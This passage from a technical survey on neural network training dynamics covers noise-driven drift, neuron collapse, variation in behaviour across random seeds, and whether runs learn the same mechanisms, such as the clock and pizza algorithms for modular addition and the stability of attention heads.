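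Recent work extends the theory towards ordinary training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*) found that training with label noise has two phases. First, the noise shrinks the weights, which takes the network out of the regime where training barely changes its features. Then the neurons line up with the correct solution. In an 18-layer image network, randomly changing between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 per cent. The network also kept more of its accuracy when Zhang and colleagues removed most of its weights.

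Large learning rates can have a similar effect without any noise. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analysed the same two-weight network and showed that oscillations from large steps even out the weights. At a learning rate of 0.2, for example, training can't settle where a² + b² is above 10, because small errors there grow from one step to the next.

It is less certain how much of this happens when the labels are clean. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to including every example twice, once with an answer that is too high and once with one that is too low. They suggest that any data a network can't fit exactly might have a similar effect. A network can't fit text exactly, because the same opening words can have many continuations, but that doesn't prove the theory describes large language models.

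The direction of the drift also depends on the optimiser and the model. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives a different quantity that Adam minimises under label noise, one more closely related to sparsity (having few non-zero weights). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cautions that the preference for flatter or simpler solutions depends on the model, so training does not always drift towards the flattest minimum.

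According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), the effective forces created by SGD's noise and finite steps break continuous symmetries but preserve discrete ones. In the two-weight network, the continuous symmetry is the freedom to enlarge a and shrink b by the same factor. The drift breaks this symmetry by making the two weights equal in size. The discrete symmetry is between a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, and the drift does not favour either. The choice among an induction head's 144 placements is also discrete, so this kind of drift gives no reason to expect one placement rather than another.

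*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proves a related result for deep linear networks. Many solutions are equally good, but SGD finds one in which the layers of any two networks represent the data in the same way, up to a rotation. A rotation can change what every individual neuron does, so two runs could learn equivalent representations and still have no matching neurons.

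### Noise that removes neurons

Noise can even move a network against the loss. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight averaged over many runs grows. But a typical run gets each factor about equally often, and since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, its weight shrinks by about 10% every two steps. After 100 steps, the weight is about half a per cent of its original size.

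Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that something similar can happen to neurons. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, SGD can't revive it, provided that the neuron outputs zero for a zero input. Near that point, the push from the loss and the noise both shrink in proportion to the weights, as in the multiplication example. In their analysis of a linear network, a pattern in the data with strength s collapses to zero if

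s < ηζ²/2

where ζ measures the noise. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Learning a pattern with s = 0.02 would lower the training loss, but the noise prevents it. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.005, and the pattern can then grow. The closer to zero it was when the learning rate fell, the longer this takes.

Two neurons with identical weights are another trap, because training keeps them identical. In trained image networks, Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. In one experiment, the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but further training at the high learning rate kept reducing the number of distinct neurons. This extra training also improved test accuracy once the learning rate was later cut. Changing the batch size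 had more complicated effects, although the theory predicts that smaller batches leave fewer distinct neurons.

This is good evidence that a network's structure can change a lot while its loss curve is flat. But some of the collapse isn't neutral, because it removes structure that would have lowered the loss. The collapse also works in the opposite direction from constructive neutral evolution, since it leaves the network with fewer distinct parts.

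### Can drift add a circuit?

Drift doesn't always simplify a network. In the earlier example of two competing three-part circuits, the strengths u₁ and u₂ started at 0.010 and 0.009. With very small steps and no noise, the weaker circuit stays at a strength of about 0.083 and supplies almost none of the output.

Label noise changes this. Each part of a circuit has a gradient of u², so

R = 3(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴)

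which is 3 if one circuit does all the work and about 2.38 if they share it equally. The noise therefore pushes the circuits towards equal shares. With the same learning rate and label noise as in the two-weight example, the weaker circuit's share rises from under 0.1 per cent to about a third in 600,000 steps. Deleting it would then raise the loss, although the network could have managed without it. If the circuits had only two parts each, R would be 2 for every split, and the noise would not favour sharing.

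This is close to constructive neutral evolution, and the drift is in the direction that a ratchet requires. But the gradient had built the second circuit up from 0.009 to 0.083 before the drift took over, and that circuit does the same job as one that the loss had already selected. The example therefore shows that drift can enlarge a duplicate, which is much easier than assembling a new kind of circuit. The effect is also fragile, because weight decay with λ above about 0.0002 would shrink the weaker circuit faster than the noise could strengthen it.

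### Leftovers, side effects and structure present before training

A structure can be useless to the finished network without being a product of drift. It may be vestigial, in which case selection explains why it arose but not why it survives. It may also be a side effect, which never lowered the loss itself but exists because something else did. For instance, a neuron that detects question marks will also respond to most sentences beginning with "who", whether or not the network uses this response. Some researchers suspect that class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category of image, are also side effects.

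Deleting a structure doesn't always identify these cases. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* suggests that a vestigial attention head may become entangled with later parts that cancel out the noise it produces. The network would then depend on a head that does nothing useful. For example, if the head adds 0.3 to an output and another part subtracts 0.3, they have no combined effect, but deleting only the head raises a squared-error loss from 0 to 0.045.

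Comparing runs can also mislead. Saphra describes 25 language models, trained from different seeds, with attention heads that follow grammatical relations. How closely the heads followed these relations did not correlate significantly with the models' loss or their scores on grammar tests. We would expect this if the heads' behaviour were a side effect, but Saphra notes that the models may not have differed enough to reveal a real influence.

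Some structure exists before training begins. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked features through 32 saved copies of two language models. Features are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to recognisable patterns. Those that responded to specific tokens already existed in the untrained models. They weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Such features can exist before training because an untrained model already gives each token its own random list of numbers, which makes tokens easy to tell apart.

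The more complex features came later. Features that responded to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those associated with induction mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The random starting weights therefore supplied simple features, but there is no sign that they contained a ready-made induction circuit.

Other experiments show that random weights can carry out much more complicated computations if training determines how the network uses them. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left a large image network's random weights unchanged and trained only a mask that determined which connections to keep. The resulting subnetwork matched the accuracy of a smaller network trained in the usual way. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the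 layers that convert tokens into lists of numbers and the final numbers back into tokens. The models could still add numbers, match brackets and recall associations from the prompt, even though everything between those layers was left random.

In both experiments, the loss selected the useful computation. Keeping or removing each of just 1,000 weights gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible subnetworks, and the gradient guided the search among them. In the transformers, the loss selected an encoding of the tokens that made the random layers useful. A random network contains an enormous number of possible computations in this sense, but it doesn't perform the useful one until training selects it.

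### A test for circuits built by drift

The strongest defensible claim for neutrality is that noise can rearrange a network without lowering its loss on the training data. Noise can even out weights, merge neurons and spread a function across several circuits, leaving the network dependent on parts it did not originally need. The only argument so far that drift can build a complex new circuit is an analogy with biology.

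A claim that some structure is neutral can be too easy to defend. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, points out that in research on brains, someone who believes in adaptation can always suppose that a puzzling feature has an undiscovered purpose, and someone who prefers history can always attribute it to earlier events. Neither explanation can be refuted as stated, so a neutral explanation needs to make a prediction that could turn out false.

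Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider the best test in biology to be rebuilding ancestral or intermediate forms and measuring what they do. Neural network researchers can save the intermediate forms during training. They could start from the weights saved before a circuit appeared, then train many copies with the usual noise and another on the full gradient, with steps small enough to prevent oscillations. A circuit built by drift should appear only in the noisy runs.

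They would also have to show that strengthening the unfinished circuit didn't lower the loss at any stage, and that its parts had no other use. A flat loss curve wouldn't show this, because in the parity task the gradient steadily built the solution while the error stayed near chance. Suppose an induction circuit formed only with noise, neither of its two heads helped before both were in place, and deleting either one afterwards raised the loss. Drift would then be the best explanation of how the network acquired it.

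## How much behaviour varies from seed to seed

The four views lead to different expectations about repeating a training run with a new seed. If the loss or volume determines the outcome, the new network should compute nearly the same function as the old one. If the starting point and history determine it, runs may separate into groups that behave differently. Drift could produce either result, since some kinds of noise make runs more alike. Researchers can begin to test these expectations by comparing only the networks' outputs.

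### Comparing the outputs of two runs

The most common measure is the spread of accuracy across seeds, usually expressed as a standard deviation. It can miss a lot, because two runs with the same accuracy may make different mistakes. Suppose runs A and B each answer 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get the same ten wrong, they agree on every question. If all of B's mistakes fall on questions that A got right, they disagree on 20. The disagreement rate is

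d = e_A + e_B − 2m

where e_A and e_B are the two error rates and m is the share of questions that both get wrong. Here m can be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, so d can be anything from 20 per cent down to 0. If the mistakes were unrelated, m would be 1 per cent and d would be 18 per cent. When questions have more than two options, two wrong answers can also differ, but the maximum is still 20 per cent.

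An in-distribution test measures disagreement between seeds only on inputs like the training data. Researchers use out-of-distribution tests to measure how much results vary across seeds on other kinds of input.

An average and a standard deviation can also hide separate groups. If five runs score 10 per cent and five score 90 per cent, the average of 50 per cent describes none of them. One simple check for bimodality is the coefficient

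(s² + 1)/k

where s is the skewness of the scores (how lopsided they are) and k is their kurtosis (how much weight the extremes have). It equals 1 when the scores take only two values, about 0.56 when they spread evenly over a range, and 0.33 for a bell curve. A single lopsided group can also score high, so it is best to plot the scores as well.

### How much of the spread is luck

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 epochs, the runs averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

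The seeds of the best-scoring runs happened to suit the particular images they were tested on, rather than producing generally better networks. Jordan divided the test images into two halves, and the quarter of runs that did best on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

Suppose, for example, that every run classifies 9,000 of the images correctly and has an even chance on each of the remaining 1,000. All the runs then have the same expected accuracy, 95 per cent. But the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 16, so the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, close to what Jordan observed. Two runs would disagree on about half of the 1,000 difficult images, or 5 per cent of the test set.

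Jordan used the same reasoning to estimate the true spread, meaning the spread in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of its score on n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

which gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points for these networks. Subtracting this variance from the observed one leaves an estimated true standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Networks trained for just four epochs were different. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, of which independent mistakes could explain only 0.22, and the estimated true figure was 0.52. Some of these briefly trained networks really were better than others.

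Jordan also linked the chance variation between runs to an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues. Among images that 30 to 40 per cent of runs classify as cats, about 30 to 40 per cent are cats. Where this holds exactly, two runs disagree on average as often as one run is wrong. For tasks with two classes, the variance due to chance is then roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With 5 per cent errors and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is again 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the variance Jordan measured on 511 two-class tasks, so a researcher can estimate this noise from a single run.

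These results are strong evidence that fully trained runs of this classifier are equally accurate, but they don't show that the runs compute the same function. After 128 epochs, networks from different seeds gave different answers for 5.19 per cent of the test images, and changing a single starting weight by 0.1 per cent caused almost as much disagreement. Most of this variation looks like separate coin tosses on difficult images, because the mistakes are nearly independent of one another. If some runs relied on the background of a photograph and others on the object, each group would tend to get the same images wrong.

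The share of the raw spread that is genuine can differ between models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated true figure was 0.21. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was genuine. Jordan attributes the larger model's variation to unstable fine-tuning.

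### Tests unlike the training data

The other exception Jordan found was test data that differ from the training data. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated the true standard deviation of their accuracy at 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

Much larger differences had already appeared in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On an in-distribution test, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. Two runs disagreed on an average of only 6.9 per cent of the examples. If their mistakes had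 been unrelated, they would have disagreed on at least 27 per cent. All 100 runs classified 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and 526 incorrectly.

They then used a test designed to expose shortcuts. "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse", but a model will get this wrong if it assumes that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across the runs, with an average of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points. Luck in the choice of sentences can't explain this much variation, because even a test of 100 pairs would add at most 5 points of standard deviation if mistakes were independent.

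Some results varied little between seeds. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", and the second reversed the roles, no run scored above 4 per cent. Performance was also fairly consistent in five of the test's six main categories. The pre-training and fine-tuning data seem to have led every seed to handle some points of grammar the same way, sometimes wrongly, but not others. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the model equally, but they measured behaviour and did not test this explanation.

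D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but may behave differently on other data. They distinguish this from a fault in the data that would mislead every run. In one medical case, doctors had marked suspicious skin lesions with ink before photographing them, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. A new seed would be unlikely to help, because the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Underspecification should instead cause failures in some runs and not others.

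They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet and tested them on altered or unfamiliar images:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

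Independent mistakes on even 10,000 pixelated images could account for at most 0.4 points, so the 2.4 points mostly reflect real differences between seeds. But the kind of change clearly matters, since the seeds made little difference to accuracy on ObjectNet.

Two of these classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images. Their error rates also rose, from about 24 per cent on ordinary images to 74 per cent on ObjectNet. The disagreement rate was roughly two-thirds of the error rate in both cases, so most of the increase in disagreement may reflect a harder test.

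No seed produced a generally robust classifier either. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between a run's scores on different kinds of altered image, so a developer can't pick a reliable model by testing on just one kind. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

These results come from older models. The larger BERT has 340 million weights, far fewer than current language models, and the image classifiers date from the same period. The results show that the seed can strongly affect behaviour that in-distribution tests don't measure, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is in today's models.

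### Separate groups or a continuous range

The history view predicts that runs fall into separate groups. McCoy and colleagues' range of 0 to 66 per cent is not enough to show this, because any continuous range can be divided into two groups.

Comparing the scores with a different measurement gives better evidence. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that uses grammar and one that relies on shared words. It reports that Juneja and colleagues found essentially the same division by checking which models lay in the same basin. Since the basins came from the loss and the scores from an unusual test, their agreement suggests that the division doesn't just reflect an arbitrary cut-off.

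Simpler tasks have produced clearer splits. McCoy and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which they trained 100 copies of each of six network designs on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some designs learned the same rule every time, while others strongly preferred one rule in some runs and the other rule in other runs. They also cite a study by Liška and colleagues in which most of 5,000 small networks failed to combine steps they had learned separately, but a few generalised well. Biderman and colleagues associate such splits with models that are just becoming capable of a task.

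### Repeating pre-training

The 100 BERT models shared one pre-training run, so comparing them can't show how much pre-training contributes to the variation. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore pre-trained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds. In one test of gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, they compared the model's gender associations for 60 occupations with official statistics on who holds those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending mainly on the pre-training seed, while accuracy was fairly steady at 62.6 per cent, give or take 1.2 points. A researcher with only one of these models might have concluded that the training procedure produced almost no bias, or a great deal, depending on the seed.

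In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of study to models that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They analysed 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the batches. They concluded that pre-training is largely stable, because accuracy and the timing of learning were similar across most seeds.

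The answers to individual questions were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the observed share of matching answers and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then stayed at about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training. If the runs choose each of four options equally often, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to only 62.5 per cent of questions. The researchers suspect that the early peak came from runs giving the same wrong answers before they had learned much.

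The models could differ in this way without having learned different strategies, because small models have to guess on many questions and their guesses need not match. But the differences do show that a stable score doesn't imply the same function.

In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the loss spiked during training and the final scores were unusually low. Van der Wal and colleagues identified these runs by looking for scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. This rule works for rare failures but can miss common ones. If three runs out of ten score zero and seven score 100 per cent, the average is 70 per cent and the standard deviation is 46 points, so the failed runs are only 1.5 standard deviations below the average. A separate analysis of statistics computed from the weights picked out the same two runs, which makes the finding more convincing.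 These statistics looked unusual long before the scores fell, but predicting the final scores from them still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Gender bias also varied widely in these models. Van der Wal and colleagues think unreliable tests explain most of this variation, whereas Sellam and colleagues found that the pre-training seed contributed a lot. The two groups used different models and tests, so both could be right.

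Limited computing power is the main obstacle to repeating such work with larger models, and Van der Wal and colleagues say it is why they stopped at 410 million weights. They mention that Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion weights each, but that the saved copies of those models were not public.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a training procedure produces a harmful behaviour in one run out of ten. The probability that n independent runs include at least one such failure is

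1 − 0.9ⁿ

so it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If no run fails, the true failure rate could still be well above zero:

| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 run in 10 | Highest failure rate still plausible if none fails (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 25 | 93% | 11% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 3% |

Estimating how often a failure occurs is harder than detecting it. Two failures in ten runs, as with the largest PolyPythias models, are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 per cent.

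More seeds don't help if the test has too few examples. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to account for the limited number of both seeds and test examples. The procedure starts from a table with one column for each seed and one row for each test example.

1. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so some seeds appear several times and others not at all.
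2. Draw the rows in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score for the new table.
4. Repeat this many times and measure how much the average varies.

Resampling only the columns shows how much uncertainty comes from the seeds, and resampling only the rows shows how much comes from the test. The total variance of the average is roughly

σ_seed²/n_seed + σ_test²/n_test

where n_seed and n_test are the numbers of seeds and examples, σ_seed is the true standard deviation between seeds, and σ_test measures how much the examples vary in difficulty. Suppose σ_seed is 2 points and σ_test is 40 points. With four seeds and 400 examples, the average has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Using 25 seeds lowers this only to 2.0, because the test alone contributes 2 points.

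Sellam and colleagues used the procedure to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with altered training text. Using the altered text from the start of pre-training seemed to work better, with an average bias correlation of 0.192, compared with 0.256 when it was added at the end. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would accept as convincing, while resampling only the 60 occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the apparent improvement could easily have been luck.

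A comparison is more precise when both versions of a model come from the same seeds, because the procedure can use the same random draws for both and remove much of the variation they share. In one such comparison, adding the altered text to the end of pre-training for each of the 25 original models reduced the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

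Runs with different seeds disagree on some inputs even when their accuracy is almost identical. Researchers still dispute whether those disagreements are noise on difficult cases or signs that the runs have learned different things. Biderman and colleagues point out that a study that averages over seeds implicitly treats their differences as noise, often without anyone having decided that it should.

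To settle the question, researchers could repeat the full training of a current model at least 30 times and test every run on a large out-of-distribution set where two plausible strategies give different answers. They could then split that set in half, as Jordan did, and check whether a run's score on one half predicts its score on the other. If it doesn't, the differences between runs are noise. If it does, and the scores form two groups, that would support the history view. Volume could still explain the groups, though, if both strategies are common among random networks that fit the data. In a small network, researchers could check this by comparing the share of runs in each group with the share of those random networks that use each strategy.

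Researchers could also add training examples that distinguish the two strategies, so that the wrong one raises the loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest using broader training data to make models more consistent. If the two groups of runs then merged, it would mean that the seed had determined only which strategy a run learned when the original loss favoured neither. If the groups remained separate, some runs would be stuck with the wrong strategy despite its higher loss.

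## Whether different seeds learn the same mechanism

Two networks trained from different seeds can give the same answers but compute them differently, or share a mechanism but give different answers because one applies it less reliably. Researchers therefore can't tell from outputs alone whether the networks learned the same mechanism, and have to look inside them.

Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. In its strong form, every run learns the same ones, while in its weak form, runs differ in which circuits they learn from a common family. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) consider it unresolved which form is correct, because nobody has systematically measured how similar the learned parts are.

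### Why mechanisms are hard to compare

A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one training run has no special relation to head 3 in another. Researchers therefore have to match heads by what they do.

Bali and colleagues match them by attention pattern, a table of how much each token in a prompt attends to itself and to each earlier token. The rows and columns are tokens, so tables from different runs are directly comparable. They calculate a head's stability as follows:

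1. Give two networks the same prompt and compute the cosine similarity between the tables of two heads. It is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if the heads attend to entirely different tokens.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Find the head in the same layer of the other network that has the highest average.
4. Repeat for all the other runs and average the best scores.

Suppose that at some position one head puts 90 per cent of its attention on the previous token and 10 per cent on the first token, while another head does the reverse. The cosine similarity between their attention patterns at that position is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. This method can miss differences in what heads copy, because an attention pattern shows only where a head reads.

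Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares representations without matching any units. For each network, it records how similar the internal activity is for every pair of prompts, then measures how well the two tables of similarities agree:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the two tables after centring, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Strong signals dominate this score. Suppose two networks both represent the length of a text with strength 10, and each also represents one other property with strength 1. In the simplest version of CKA, their score is about 0.9999 even if the two other properties are unrelated.

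A shared representation need not mean a shared mechanism either. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could read from the networks' activity how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that carried this information had little effect on accuracy. When they stopped the networks from attending to the bracket they had to match, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

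An interchange intervention tests directly whether a network uses a component. Researchers run the network on two prompts that require different answers, then replace the component's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second. If the network now gives the second prompt's answer, the component carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

One network may also have several valid circuits. Suppose two heads each add 0.6 to the score of the right answer, and the network answers correctly whenever the total exceeds 0.5. A researcher who removes unnecessary heads one at a time will remove whichever of the two they test first and keep the other. Either circuit works, so finding different circuits in two training runs doesn't prove that the runs learned different mechanisms.

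### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied test case. It works like a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers can solve it with what researchers now call the clock algorithm:

1. Place each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency. It sets how many times the numbers go round the circle.
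2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With k = 1 on the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 have angles of 300° and 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle for 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, discovered a second algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

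cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, as does the midpoint of 0 and 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is nearest, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The score for candidate c is

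|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This algorithm needs absolute values instead of multiplication. Two ordinary neurons are enough to compute |x|, because one can pass on x when x is positive, the other can pass on −x when x is negative, and their outputs can be added.

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but three tests showed that the network with constant attention used the pizza algorithm:

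- In the pizza algorithm, the scores depend only on the sum of the two input points, so their gradients with respect to both inputs are the same. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.
- The pizza's score for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of this score among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. The ratio should be low for a pizza, and it was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
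- When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in its scores. The clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but 0 and 29 come close. At frequency k = 1, their score is multiplied by only 0.027. At k = 2, they are almost next to each other and the factor is 0.999. For each of its three main circles, the network had formed a second circle with double the frequency. These extra circles hardly affected the finished network, and on their own they gave the right answer for only 16.7 per cent of sums. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they helped early in training, before weight decay reduced their role.

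The two networks had different architectures, so this comparison can't show that the seed determines the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes to the initialisation can also lead to a different algorithm, and that networks often run several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel. They found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention.

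### One algorithm or two

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied the more general problem of combining operations in a mathematical group, which is a set of operations such as the rotations of a square or the ways of shuffling five cards. They found that small networks learned to represent each operation as a matrix and to combine operations by multiplying the matrices. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and in modular addition each frequency provides one. Different runs used different sets and learned them in different orders. This is evidence for weak universality, since one could predict the family of circuits but not which ones a particular run would learn.

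*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends this argument to the clock and the pizza. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Each remainder alone leaves several evenly spaced candidates, but only 8 is in both sets.

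Neurons with the same frequency narrow down the answer in a similar way. In one of Zhong's pizza networks, the neurons with frequency 15 respond strongly to numbers about 3.93 (59/15) apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Neurons with other frequencies respond strongly to other sets of numbers, and the right answer is the number common to all the sets. The clock networks show the same pattern.

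The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared description explains why a network needs several frequencies, but not how it combines the inputs at each one. Someone who knew only the shared algorithm could not have predicted how the two networks would behave when damaged. With only one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's didn't depend on the difference.

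### Why runs use different frequencies

Frequencies k and 59 − k give the same circle in opposite directions, so 29 distinct frequencies are available to a network with p = 59. None is better than the others when the training data contain every sum. If we rename each number n as 2n, the addition table stays correct, but a circle that had frequency 2 now has frequency 1. The loss over all sums is therefore the same for both frequencies.

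The loss favours using several frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises a network's computation as the sum of the clock scores over all the frequencies it uses. With frequency 17 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. With frequencies 3 and 15 added, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94. Zhong's constant-attention network relied on these three frequencies, but there are 3,654 possible sets of three.

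Small differences in the starting weights influence which frequencies a network keeps. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found that a network starts with traces of many frequencies, and that those with larger initial signals and gradients are more likely to remain after training. Networks with more dimensions for representing each number kept more frequencies.

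*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that if all frequencies start with the same magnitude in a single neuron's weights, the one with the smallest initial misalignment always comes to dominate. Misalignment is roughly how far the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights for a frequency are out of phase. A small initial lead becomes decisive, as in the earlier example of two competing three-part circuits. The proof covers only frequencies within one neuron, so it doesn't predict exactly which set of frequencies a whole network will use.

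Two runs can use different frequencies and still have the same kind of mechanism, but the training method can also affect how many frequencies a network depends on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that, for p = 31, networks trained with a modified learning rule depended on more frequencies than networks trained in the usual way.

### Attention heads across repeated runs

Bali and colleagues looked for this kind of variation in language models. They trained 26 configurations, which differed in the number of layers and heads, the optimiser, and whether the network had other layers besides attention. They trained the 24 configurations with two, four or eight layers 50 times each. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and they trained these five times each, for a total of 1,210 runs.

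Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let a head match one in any layer of the other network, scores rose slightly and the pattern stayed the same. Most heads still matched one in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

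The perfect score in the first layer may overstate the agreement between runs. Heads in the early and late layers resembled other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle were more distinctive. A head that resembles the others in its layer will have a good match in almost any run, even if the runs divide the work among their heads differently. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the scores depend on the prompts as well as the heads.

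Training with weight decay made heads more stable, and the models predicted text about as well as those trained without it. The improvement was clear in all the attention-only models and in ordinary models with eight or 12 layers, but small in shallower ordinary models. Layers whose heads had larger query weights tended to be less stable, and weight decay limits how large weights grow. The result fits the earlier finding that weight decay erases some traces of the starting weights, although some variation remained here.

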